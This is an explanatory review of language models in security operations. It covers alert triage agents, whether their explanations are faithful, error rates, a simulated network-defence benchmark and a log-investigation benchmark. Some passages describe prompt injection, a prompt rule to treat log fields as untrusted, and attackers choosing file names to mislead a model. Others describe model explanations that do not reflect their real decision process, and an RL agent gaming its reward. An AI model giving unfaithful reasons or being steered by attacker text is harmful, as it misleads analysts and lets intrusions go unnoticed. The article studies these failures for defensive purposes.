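# Language models as decision-makers in security operations: how well they explain their actions and how reliably they reason

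## How a language model makes and explains a security decision

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems, investigates signs of intrusion and responds to attacks. Organisations now give part of this work to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. The model reads a security alert, searches the logs, decides whether the alert matters and writes a justification in plain language. Google sells one such system, which had investigated more than 5 million alerts by June 2026, according to TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds*.

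Analysts read these justifications to check the decision against the evidence and to learn how the system decides. A justification can help with one of these and not the other, and a convincing justification can accompany a wrong decision.

### From alert to decision

*Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes the work of a SOC as detection, analysis and response. Detection software monitors network traffic, servers and laptops, and raises an alert when some activity matches a rule. The alerts and the logs behind them go into a searchable store called a security information and event management system (SIEM). In triage, a tier-1 analyst, often a junior member of the team, opens each alert and either dismisses it, which closes it, or escalates it to a more experienced colleague for deeper investigation. If the attack is real,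 the team contains it, for instance by isolating a machine, blocking a web domain or resetting an account.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) gives an ordinary example from a replay of recorded company traffic. A rule fires because the user rebecca.blake has logged in to the mail server from an address inside the network. The detector rates the event's severity 3 out of 15. The alert alone doesn't show whether the user or someone who stole her password logged in, so an analyst would search the SIEM for other logins by the same account, failed attempts and other activity from the same address. The logs show seven successful logins in three minutes, all from the same internal address, and no failures. A mail program that keeps reconnecting leaves this pattern, so the right decision is to dismiss the alert.

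A real intrusion differs mostly in what happens around the alert. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues reconstructed one from November 2021 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. At 03:42 an attacker got into a server through a misconfigured database, and two minutes later downloaded three files to it. The attacker then used the server to scan at least 250 outside machines and try 1,069 web logins, and the monitoring tool raised an alert for each of those attempts. Analysts cut the server's traffic, opened a ticket, confirmed that the download was malicious, then suspended related servers and blocked access to the database.

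Over four years this SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them belonged to successful attacks. At least 27% came from failed attacks. Another 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matches a suspicious pattern but the activity has a legitimate explanation. *99% False Positives*, an interview study of 21 security practitioners by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also traced most supposed false alarms to benign triggers. So the hard part of triage is usually finding out whether the activity is normal for this account, on this machine, in this organisation.

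### The agent loop

An LLM agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop. The model writes a request in a fixed format, an ordinary program runs it and returns the result as text, and the model reads the result and writes its next step. In the benchmark that Tsegai and colleagues built, the agent starts with one alert. It can fetch related alerts by rule, machine and time, search for events involving a given user or address, count alerts over a period, look for spikes and rare combinations, and look up which machine is which. It stops when it writes a verdict with a justification.

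Some systems gather the evidence before calling the model. Canale's *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested the basic form of one such triage stage, which gives the model an alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some background on the accounts and machines involved. The model returns a verdict, a confidence and the identifiers of the events it relies on. A verdict of "benign" with a confidence of 0.7 or more closes the alert. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a design between these two. The agent makes an initial assessment and ends the investigation immediately if the alert looks low-risk. Otherwise it runs a set of standard look-ups, then chooses further searches based on what it has found. After an average of 60 seconds, the analyst sees a disposition (true or false positive), a confidence level, a summary explanation and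 a timeline of the steps.

Working in a loop lets the model check a suspicion against the logs, which it can't do in a single reading. But Vinay (2025), in *The Evolution of Agentic AI in Cybersecurity*, points out that a wrong early hypothesis leads to a poor query, whose results feed the next step, so the error becomes more entrenched as the investigation goes on. The model's earlier guesses therefore partly determine the evidence it has at the end.

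The mail login alert is an example of a complete agent decision. Tsegai and colleagues gave it to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which retrieved the seven logins and classified them as an attack with a confidence of 0.95. Its explanation was that the logins were too close together for a person to have typed them and matched scripted access. Their system then passed the verdict and the evidence, but not the agent's private reasoning, to a second instance of the model. That instance generated the objection that the logs contained no failed logins and no logins from outside. A third instance compared the two positions and closed the alert. The first agent had reached the wrong conclusion from correct facts (seven logins from one address in three minutes), and its tone would also have suited a real attack.

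### Text written before, with and after the verdict

An explanation can come from three points in this process. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. A stated reason is the justification it writes with the verdict for the analyst to read. Someone can also ask for an explanation afterwards, in a second call that gives the alert, the logs and the verdict to the same model or a different one.

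The order matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. A trace can therefore shape the verdict that follows, but a justification written after the verdict in the same reply cannot have shaped it. When a second call produces the explanation, it works from the written record, as a human colleague would, and can at best reconstruct what happened in the first call.

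The trace is not necessarily the true explanation of a verdict, since a model may write several paragraphs of analysis and reach the verdict it would have reached without them. The analyst may also never see the trace. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its developer documentation that the visible "thinking" text is a summary of the model's reasoning and never the raw chain of thought. Many of its models return no thinking text by default.

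*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general problem with written justifications. A model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer, and has no separate access to information about how it reached that answer. According to the paper, asking for an explanation can also change the answer, so an agent that must justify its verdicts may decide differently than it otherwise would.

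Ordinary software, rather than the model, records the agent's tool calls, so the log reliably shows which searches the agent ran and what they returned. An analyst can see from it, for example, that the agent never searched for failed logins. The log doesn't show how much each result influenced the agent's decision.

### Plausible, correct and faithful

The usual terms for judging such texts come from research on explainable AI. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) calls an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning, and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. In security work, an explanation also needs to be correct, meaning that its claims about the evidence and the attack are true. The justification for the mail login is incorrect because the attack did not exist, even though the facts it cited were accurate.

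To see how these properties differ, suppose that at 02:14 a laptop in the finance department runs an attacker's script, which downloads a file from an unfamiliar web domain. The agent escalates the resulting alert and explains that the domain is two days old and that no other machine in the company has ever contacted it. The analyst confirms both claims. So far, the explanation is plausible and correct, and the verdict is right.

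Now suppose the alert arrived with the label "severity: high", and the agent escalated it because of that label. If someone changes only the label to "low", the agent dismisses the alert. If someone instead removes the domain's age and history, the agent still escalates. The stated reason was true and would have justified the decision, but it did not cause it. This mismatch between reason and cause does no harm for this alert, but it does when a similar attack arrives with a low severity label and the analyst expects the agent to catch it because of the domain.

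The agent might instead dismiss the same alert, explaining that the script's file name shows it is the IT department's nightly update, when in fact the attacker chose that name. If the agent would have escalated the alert under any other file name, the explanation is faithful, because it gives the real reason for the verdict, but it is also incorrect, and so is the verdict. Whether the explanation is plausible depends on the reader. A new analyst might accept it, but one who knows that the nightly update runs at eleven would not. The explanation is also useful to anyone who maintains the system, because it identifies a weakness to fix, the agent's reliance on file names.

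Arithmetic provides a well-documented example of the first combination, a right answer explained by a method that did not produce it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum, and another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is valid but differs from the computation the paper found. The paper's technique captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so it does not yet offer a way to check an investigation that runs to thousands of words.

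A citation can also support an answer that did not depend on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), which deals with systems that answer questions and cite documents, describes a model that has already learned the capital of Germany in training and then finds a document that gives the same answer. The event identifiers in a triage verdict are citations too. An analyst can open event 17 and confirm that it is suspicious without learning whether the verdict would have been different if event 17 had been missing.

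*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested twelve openly available reasoning models on 7,186 problems in areas such as mathematics, code and law, and classed 49.7% of the outputs as unfaithful. An output passes its behavioural test if the trace, explanation and answer keep to one position or openly justify a change, and if inserting a faulty argument into the trace changes what follows. Most outputs that failed were inconsistent. With model and task controlled for, accuracy had only a weak and statistically insignificant relation to faithfulness. None of the tasks was a security investigation, so the 49.7% can't be assumed to hold in a SOC. The weak relation to accuracy is more relevant here, because it means that a model's record of correct verdicts is poor evidence that its explanations are faithful. Other tests, used in later cases, remove evidence that the model cites, or plant a hint and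 check whether the explanation mentions it.

Some papers use "faithful" differently. In *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that checks reasoning step by step, a step is faithful if it stays true to the text the model was given, which is closer to what "correct" means above. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step in this sense, 49.5% still reached the right answer.

Whether a model's reasons must be faithful as well as correct seems to depend on how people use them. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating a model's explanation as an argument for a person to evaluate, valuable for the assumptions and alternatives it raises, but they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The second claim seems too strong for a single alert, because an analyst who has verified the age of the domain has a sound reason to act, whatever led the model to its decision. It is much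 more persuasive for a SOC that lets the agent close alerts alone, because people there use the reasons mainly as a sample to judge how the agent will treat the alerts they never read.

### Counting the errors

Whether the decisions are right is a separate question, and a matter of counting. In triage the positive class is "attack". A false positive is then a benign alert that the agent escalates, and a false negative is an attack that it dismisses. (SOC staff also use "false positive" for the original alert, when the detection rule fired on something harmless. An agent that gives the verdict "false positive" is dismissing the alert.) The standard measures are:

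- Recall: the share of attack alerts that the agent escalates.
- Precision: the share of escalated alerts that are attacks.
- False positive rate: the share of benign alerts that the agent escalates.
- F1: the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose an agent with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% reviews 10,000 alerts, 10 of them from attacks. The expected counts are as follows.

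| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Benign | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

The agent raises about 500 false alarms in each batch of this size and misses one attack in every two batches. Precision is 9.5 / 509, or 1.9%, and F1 is below 0.04. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 95%, but an agent that dismissed everything would score 99.9%. The agent still helps by cutting the queue by 95%, but at 30 minutes per manual review, Google's figure for a typical case, the 500 false alarms would take 250 hours to review.

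Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system. On his assumptions, the rate had to be around 1 in 100,000. In the example above, a false positive rate of about 1 in 1,000 would bring precision to 50%. At the supercomputing centre, where attacks were ten times rarer, the same precision would require a rate of about 1 in 10,000.

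Precision in a test also depends on how common attacks are. In the main test of Tsegai and colleagues, 225 of the 1,247 alerts, or 18%, are attacks. On that mixture, the hypothetical agent would have a precision of about 81%, although the same behaviour gives 1.9% in the example. Recall and the false positive rate carry over better from a test to a working SOC, provided that the attacks and the benign activity are similar. Precision and F1 carry over only if attacks are about equally common in both.

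An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. Calibration can only be judged over many cases, so one confident mistake, like the 0.95 on the mail login, does not show that an agent is poorly calibrated. Calibration matters most where the confidence score triggers an action, such as closing an alert. Even if the confidence scores in Canale's basic triage stage were perfectly calibrated, three in ten of the alerts it closed at exactly 0.7 would be attacks. Canale also tested a stricter policy that lets the model close an alert only if its confidence is at least 0.9 and a separate risk score is below 0.9.

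### Evidence that an opponent writes

In security, unlike in most other uses of language models, an adversary writes some of the input. The attacker chooses the file names, the web addresses, the text of the phishing email and often the account names that appear in the logs. Some attackers also use prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction. Canale's triage prompt therefore tells the model to treat every field as untrusted data. But evidence can mislead a model without containing an instruction, as the file name in the invented alert did.

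A recall of 95% on past attacks does not guarantee similar recall against a new attacker. An attacker who discovers that a certain file name leads the model to dismiss an alert can reuse that name on every machine, and recall against that attacker may be close to zero.

An agent's missed attacks are also harder to notice than its false alarms. An analyst who reviews an escalated alert can see that it was harmless, but a dismissed alert may get no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues stress, and the SOC may learn of the attack only when the damage appears. A working SOC can therefore measure its agent's precision from day to day but has no comparable measure of its recall. Comparing the agent with people helps only in part. Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* describes evaluating the company's agent by "verdict alignment" with human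 analysts who investigate the same alert, which counts a mistake that both make as a success. Some attacks also never reach triage. Network alerts could not reveal 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with their alert data. Much of the evidence on recall therefore comes from simulations and replayed intrusions, where the experimenters know in advance which events the attacker caused.

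## Simulated network defence: language models compared with reinforcement learning

Most research on automated response to intrusions has used reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent acts in a simulated network, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase it. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network that maps current observations to an action without giving a reason. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) proposed language models as a remedy. A language model's training text already covers many kinds of attack, so the model can choose an action without training in the simulator and explain the choice in a sentence. The researchers tested both kinds of defender in the same simulation.

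### The CAGE 4 simulation

The simulation, which runs on a simulator called CybORG, comes from the fourth in a series of public competitions run by TTCP, a defence research partnership whose members include Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a fictional military base that operates drones. Two deployed networks each have a restricted zone and an operational zone, and a headquarters network has three zones. Each of the four deployed zones has its own defender, and a fifth defender protects the whole headquarters network. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends and always keeps a foothold there. Simulated users work on every machine. They occasionally set off false alerts or open a phishing email that lets the attacker in.

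An episode lasts 500 steps. The defenders have these actions:

| Action | Effect | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts (runs automatically) | 1 |
| Analyse | Examines suspicious files on one machine | 2 |
| DeployDecoy | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert if the attacker touches it | 2 |
| Remove | Stops malicious processes on one machine | 3 |
| Restore | Resets one machine to a known good state | 5 |
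| BlockTraffic, AllowTraffic | Closes or opens traffic between zones | 1 |
| Sleep | Does nothing | 1 |

The team starts at zero and can only lose points. It loses points when a user cannot work or reach a service, when a user connects to a compromised service, and when the attacker disrupts a machine with an action called Impact. Most penalties are between 1 and 5 points, but a user's failed task in an operational zone loses the team 10 while that zone's mission is active. The defenders can cause losses themselves, because users cannot work on a machine during a Restore and cannot reach services behind a blocked connection.

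### What the model reads and writes

Castro and colleagues translated each defender's observations into text: the mission phase, the last action and whether it had succeeded, messages from the other defenders, and a list of suspicious activity. A fixed prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert defending a network, defined the actions and gave sample replies, but did not mention a simulation or a score. Each step was a separate call containing only this prompt and the current observation, so the model could not see its earlier reasons or anything it had observed more than one step before. By contrast, the investigating agents in the previous section accumulate evidence as they work.

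The model replied in JSON, a text format with named fields, giving an action and a reason for it. If the software could not parse the reply, the defender did nothing for that step. When the prompt did not define the Remove action, the model misinterpreted it as disconnecting the machine from the network.

The rules let each defender broadcast eight bits per step but leave their meaning open. The team gave them this format, which the RL defenders used as well:

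- Bits 0 to 4: one bit per defender, set to 1 if the sender has detected malicious activity coming from that defender's network.
- Bits 5 and 6: the worst compromise in the sender's own network, where 00 is none, 01 a scan or remote exploit, 10 user-level access and 11 administrator access.
- Bit 7: 1 if the sender is waiting for an action to finish.

Suppose defender 3 broadcasts 01000101, with bit 0 on the left. Bit 1 is 1, which means defender 3 has detected malicious activity coming from defender 1's network. Bits 5 and 6 are 10, which means an attacker has user-level access to a machine in defender 3's own network. The last bit shows that defender 3 is busy. The format has no field for the sender's identity, so the receiver has to work it out from the rest of the observation.

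### The scores

For their main comparison, Castro and colleagues tested a team of five defenders running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and a team of five RL defenders. The RL team used KEEP, a competition entry from the company Cybermonic, retrained with the new message format. Both teams faced the standard attacker and four variants, including a stealthy one and one that favoured Impact, and each experiment ran for two episodes. The RL team averaged -493 points (standard deviation 95.9), compared with -2547.2 (standard deviation 498.8) for the language model team. Against the attacker that favoured Impact, the language model team did worse than no defence.

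Two episodes is a very small sample. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026), an audit of the benchmark, found that the scores of KEEP's released version vary by about 60 points between runs of the same episode, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. Small differences between teams are therefore meaningless at this sample size, but a gap of about 2,050 points is far too large for this randomness to explain.

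The language model was also slow. An experiment took 4,704.6 seconds on average with five language model defenders, about 104 times as long as the 45.2 seconds with five RL defenders. Over two episodes and five defenders, the language model's time comes to about 0.9 seconds per decision, which would be quick in a SOC but is too slow for the competition. An entry must complete 100 episodes in three hours, and at this speed they would take about 65 hours.

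Castro and colleagues reply that the scoring suits RL. The RL team had trained on the penalties that determined its score, while the language model's prompt left them out to keep the task realistic. The penalties also mostly measure lost service, but a real attacker may quietly hold administrator rights for months without interrupting anything. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, who organised the challenge, partly support this in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, where they write that they designed it specifically to test RL with several agents.

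This is a good reason not to treat the gap as a measure of general defensive skill. It is less convincing as an explanation of the whole gap, because the prompt warned the model that Restore and BlockTraffic disrupt users. The prompt's wording may also have contributed. In preliminary trials with a single language model defender, GPT-4o-mini scored -3810 when the prompt gave it the expert role and -2888 with plain instructions. The team still used the expert role in the main experiment.

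A penalty missing from the published tables may also have lowered the GPT-4o-mini team's score. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every Restore order, including orders it discards because the defender is still busy. KEEP waits until it is free. The language model could not choose to wait, because its prompt omitted the Sleep action to keep the defender active. A team that kept ordering Restores while busy could lose hundreds of points in an episode without affecting the network. Castro and colleagues give action counts only for an o3-mini defender, which avoided Restore, so how many points the GPT-4o-mini team lost this way is unknown.

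### What the 499 reasons show

To study the explanations, Castro and colleagues took one episode in which o3-mini controlled one defender and KEEP controlled the other four, the highest-scoring arrangement that included a language model. After dropping the first step, they had 499 pairs, each made up of an action and the reason given for it. They converted each reason into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning, compressed the lists to three dimensions and used k-means to sort them into four clusters. GPT-4o summarised each cluster in a sentence, and the researchers also wrote their own summaries.

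| Reasons | Situation described | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | Nothing suspicious, and the defender is free | DeployDecoy or Analyse as a precaution |
| 103 | Repeated low-level connection alerts, or a warning from another defender | Analyse, or Remove after a warning |
| 93 | An earlier DeployDecoy or Analyse failed | Analyse, to find the cause |
| 101 | A decoy is still being set up | Analyse, to check the decoy and look for early signs of attack |

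Castro and colleagues see a structured defensive strategy in these clusters. The reasons are plausible in the sense of the previous section, since a human defender might give any of them. But clustering cannot show that they are correct. It groups texts by subject, so a reason based on a misread message can end up in the same cluster as one based on a message the model read properly.

The researchers found several such errors when they read the log themselves. The model attributed a message from defender 3 to defender 4, and in some reasons it changed the meaning of an action. Mistaking the sender is serious here because it places the intrusion in the wrong part of the network. The researchers also report that their language model defenders misread compromise levels and security events. The paper gives no count of the errors, so readers cannot calculate what share of the 499 reasons was correct.

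The rules of the simulation cast doubt on some of the other reasons. A decoy fails if a legitimate service is already running in its place, so in at least some of the 93 reasons about failed actions, the model may have treated the effect of an ordinary rule as a possible sign of attack. Another 101 reasons cite unfinished decoys, but Rice and colleagues point out that the simulator silently discards any order to a busy defender. Whenever the decoy really was unfinished, the Analyse action that the model justified never took place, so up to a fifth of the explanations may describe actions that did not happen. The discarded orders carried no penalty, since only Restore does. The model had to name an action at every step and could not choose to wait, which probably explains these orders better than its stated reasons do.

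The study did not test whether the model's stated reasons drove its actions. Testing this requires changing what the model claims to rely on, as a later case does by removing the cited evidence. This would have been easy here because every decision was one self-contained call. For example, at a step where the model chose Remove and cited a warning from another defender, an experimenter could set the compromise bits in that message to 00, repeat the call several times to allow for random variation, and count how often the model still chose Remove.

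The paper also describes the RL agent, KEEP, as passive because its action counts include so many Sleeps, but according to Rice and colleagues, KEEP cannot choose Sleep. The simulator records a Sleep at each step on which a defender is still busy, so a five-step Restore probably appeared as one Restore and four Sleeps. KEEP's apparent caution was largely time spent waiting for actions to finish, which shows how easily an explanation based on outside observation can go wrong.

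A simulator offers a better way to judge decisions because it tracks which machines the attacker controls. Rice and colleagues checked KEEP's released version this way and found that 45.6% of its Restores were on machines where an attacker was present just before the Restore finished. Averaged over time, attackers were present on 18.9% of the machines that the defenders could restore, so KEEP did much better than chance but still reset clean machines more often than compromised ones. The same check on the language model's actions would have shown how many of its reasons led to a useful response.

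### Language models as teachers

The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far behind current ones, so its scores are weak evidence of how well a language model could do in CAGE 4 today. *COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) still cites the study for the view that language models address the limited explainability of RL. Its own system, which proposes changes to firewalls and other devices, does not depend on this view. The system runs the original attack again on the altered network and counts a change as a success only if the attack makes less progress and legitimate connections still work. By that test, 46.7% of the changes succeeded.

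Other researchers have used RL for the defence itself and language models to improve its training. *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025) reports that advice from a language model speeds up learning in CAGE 2, an earlier and simpler challenge. The language model took about 3.69 seconds to reply, while the RL agent took milliseconds. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the rewards. The human experts' version deducted 20 points from the defender for each decoy. When the researchers asked for a more proactive defender, one of the model's versions instead gave 20 points per decoy and deducted 5 for doing nothing.

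Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the Expert*, use the model as an occasional adviser. During training, their system collects moments at which an attacker has just reached a new machine. At regular intervals it describes a selection of them to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which recommends an action for each machine. The RL agent still makes every choice, but its reward for a step of this kind becomes

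r' = r + 0.01 × w(a)

where r is the simulator's reward and w(a) is a weight for the action a that the agent chose. If the model recommends Analyse, then Analyse has a weight of 1, Restore 0.5 and Remove 0.3. An action without a weight earns no bonus. Bad advice can therefore add at most 0.01 to the reward for any one step.

In CAGE 2, against an attacker that heads straight for the most important server, the advised agent scored -61.3 after 100,000 training steps, compared with -89.7 for ordinary RL. After 300,000 steps, the scores were -17.9 and -21.5, so the advice mainly saved training time in this test. But in one of the four settings, CAGE 1 with an attacker that sweeps through the network, the final scores were further apart, at -9.7 with advice and -27.7 without.

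Martinez and colleagues discard the language model after training because they consider it too slow for live defence and consider relying on its output there a security risk. The deployed defender is therefore an ordinary RL policy, which does not provide the written explanations that Castro and colleagues hoped for. An operator can read the advice or the reward table, but neither shows what the policy learned from it.

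### Explaining an RL agent directly

An RL policy does not explain its actions in words, but researchers can measure which inputs affect it. A common method, SHAP, divides the credit for a result among the inputs using Shapley values, an idea from game theory. For example, a defender might have two inputs, one showing which machines the attacker has accessed and the other showing which it has scanned. Suppose its average score is -100 with neither input, -60 with access alone, -80 with scans alone and -30 with both. Access information adds 40 points if it is added first and 50 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 45. Scan information adds 20 or 30 points, so its Shapley value is 25. The two values add up to the full improvement of 70 points.

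*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applied SHAP to several trained defenders. Information about the attacker's access mattered most for all of them, followed by information about scans. The defender's own previous action had the lowest SHAP value. The researchers also used ablation, which measures the loss in performance when an input is removed, and removing the previous action still noticeably reduced performance. Both methods test how the policy depends on its inputs, which the clusters of o3-mini's written reasons could not do.

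These results are harder for an analyst to use, because a ranking of inputs over many episodes does not explain a particular decision, such as why the defender reset a certain server. SHAP can also score the inputs to a single decision, but Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, object that such scores ignore the sequence of events that led up to it and that methods of this kind can be manipulated into giving misleading explanations.

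Goel and colleagues' own method follows the agent during training. It tracks the agent's estimate of the future reward from each action, the errors in those estimates, and the past experiences that the training process repeats most often. They tested it on simulated attackers. It can help a developer notice, for example, that an agent is collecting reward by repeating a worthless connection without advancing the attack. The method is meant for people who build and debug agents, and Goel and colleagues have not yet tested it with security practitioners.

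## Log investigation: accurate explanations of attacks and many false alarms

Castro and colleagues could not say what share of their defender's reasons was correct. Measuring this requires a detailed record of each attack to check the explanations against. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues assembled such records for a benchmark called AuditBench and used them to score the verdicts and explanations of five language models (*Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, 2026).

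The models read audit logs, in which an operating system records low-level activity on one machine, such as a process reading a file, starting another process or opening a network connection. The entries have no labels such as "theft", so an investigator has to infer what somebody was trying to do from many small events.

### The scenarios and the tasks

AuditBench has 51 scenarios and four tasks:

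- Classification: decide whether an alert comes from a real attack. This is triage.
- Persistence: find changes that let an attacker return later, such as a new scheduled task.
- Lateral movement: find connections that could give an attacker control of another machine.
- Exfiltration: find the user's files that left the machine.

For 25 of the scenarios, the researchers produced the activity themselves on Linux and Windows virtual machines. They chose techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and recorded when they carried out each step. One attack encrypts files and then deletes the originals and the keys. Five of the 25 are harmless, including one in which a user browses the web, reads email and plays Sudoku.

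The other 26 scenarios come from OpTC, a 2019 exercise run for DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which testers attacked a network of 500 to 1,000 Windows machines. The organisers published a timeline of the attacks, but its times were often off by some seconds. Three researchers therefore searched the logs for the file names, addresses and process numbers in the timeline, and usually kept the entries within ten seconds of a match. Ten of these scenarios are benign, and five of those cover the logs around false alarms from Velox, a recent attack detector, so they resemble the alerts that reach a SOC.

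The models had no tools. Each received the relevant stretch of log in pieces, usually of 400 lines, and judged each piece separately. The models therefore did not have to search for evidence, which can be the hardest part. In *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), five models had to find malicious events in a database of raw Windows logs. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged only 3.8% of these events on average.

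For each suspicious activity, the model had to return the key log lines, the evidence for an attack, the evidence against, a "deliberation" weighing the two, and a verdict of low, medium or high suspicion. Only "high" counted as a detection. The deliberation comes before the verdict, so it can influence the verdict. Outside classification, the model also had to get the details right. In the exfiltration task, for example, it had to name the stolen file and the time it left.

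### Attacks found and false alarms

Most tests used condensed logs, in which each line links a process to a file, another process or a network address. Condensing reduced one five-minute recording from 1,229,728 lines to 5,198. The table combines the results on condensed logs from both halves of the benchmark.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
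| **Classification** | | | | | |
| Attacks found, of 10 | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) | 7 (70%) | 10 (100%) | 10 (100%) |
| Benign pieces flagged, of 166 | 15 (9%) | 134 (81%) | 12 (7%) | 133 (80%) | 24 (14%) |
| **Lateral movement** | | | | | |
| Attacks found, of 24 | 2 (8%) | 11 (46%) | 5 (21%) | 12 (50%) | 5 (21%) |
| False alarms in 81,071 lines | 3 (0.004%) | 45 (0.056%) | 12 (0.015%) | 41 (0.051%) | 19 (0.023%) |
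| **Persistence** | | | | | |
| Attacks found, of 9 | 5 (56%) | 8 (89%) | 7 (78%) | 7 (78%) | 4 (44%) |
| False alarms in 72,646 lines | 3 (0.004%) | 42 (0.058%) | 8 (0.011%) | 25 (0.034%) | 18 (0.025%) |
| **Exfiltration** | | | | | |
| Attacks found, of 7 | 7 (100%) | 7 (100%) | 5 (71%) | 7 (100%) | 3 (43%) |
| False alarms in 76,396 lines | 3 (0.004%) | 37 (0.048%) | 4 (0.005%) | 18 (0.024%) | 5 (0.007%) |

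Anand and colleagues conclude that the models tend to be too suspicious. This is clearest in classification, where both Gemini models flagged about 80% of benign log pieces. Their perfect recall on that task means little, because an attack scenario counts as found if the model flags any piece of it. Nine of the ten attack scenarios had at least three pieces, and a model that flagged 80% of pieces at random would flag at least one of three 99% of the time. GPT-5 and Llama 4 also found all ten attacks but flagged far fewer benign pieces, which requires some ability to tell attacks from benign activity.

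The scoring is more lenient for benign scenarios because it counts each flagged piece separately. GPT-5 flagged 3 of the 21 benign pieces in the researchers' own recordings, or 14%. If one flagged piece counted as flagging the whole scenario, as it does for attacks, GPT-5 would have been wrong about one to three of the five benign scenarios, or 20% to 60%.

In the other tasks, the false positive rate is a tiny share of log lines, but malicious lines are an even smaller share. In *Analyzing the Usefulness of the DARPA OpTC Dataset in Cyber Threat Detection*, Anjum, Iqbal and Hamelin (2021) counted 292,367 malicious events among the 17.4 billion in OpTC, or about 17 per million. At Gemini 2.5 Pro's false positive rate in the persistence task, a million lines would produce about 580 false alarms.

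Across these three tasks, the five models reported 95 real attacks and raised 283 false alarms, so an analyst would find that about one report in four was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in 26 of its 150 reports, and GPT-5 in 14 of 23. GPT-5's caution also led it to miss 22 of the 24 lateral movements. It would have found nine if "medium" verdicts had counted too. The same change would have raised the share of benign pieces that Llama 4 flagged in classification from 14% to 81%, so the two models clearly used "medium" differently.

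Larger models were not always better. On condensed logs, the best of the three smaller models matched or beat the better of the two large ones in six of eight comparisons. But taking the best of three rather than two favors the smaller models, and seven of the eight comparisons involved five attacks or fewer. Across both halves of the benchmark, GPT-5 has the highest F1 in every task except lateral movement, although it leads GPT-5 mini in persistence by only 0.59 to 0.58. The Gemini family provides stronger evidence that larger models are not always better, since Flash and Pro each found 36 of the 50 attacks, but Flash raised 84 false alarms outside classification and Pro raised 124.

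All five models date from 2025, and the exact figures depend on the prompt as well as the model. A revised prompt with more specific definitions and examples raised GPT-5 mini's F1 for persistence from 0.12 to 0.58, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's F1 for classification from 0.22 to 0.13. The researchers revised the prompt after examining false alarms in some of their own recordings, so the scores on those recordings may be somewhat too high.

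### Scoring the explanations

Anand and colleagues scored each explanation by comparing it with a one-paragraph account of what had happened. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the account from the documented attack steps and the catalogue's description of the technique. A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rated from 1 to 5 how well the account supported the explanation. It raised the score for real attack behaviour and details such as the name of a malicious file, and lowered it for contradictions and irrelevant harmless activity.

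When the five models found an attack, they usually described it well, with average scores of 3.79 for classification, 4.64 for lateral movement, 4.42 for persistence and 4.23 for exfiltration.

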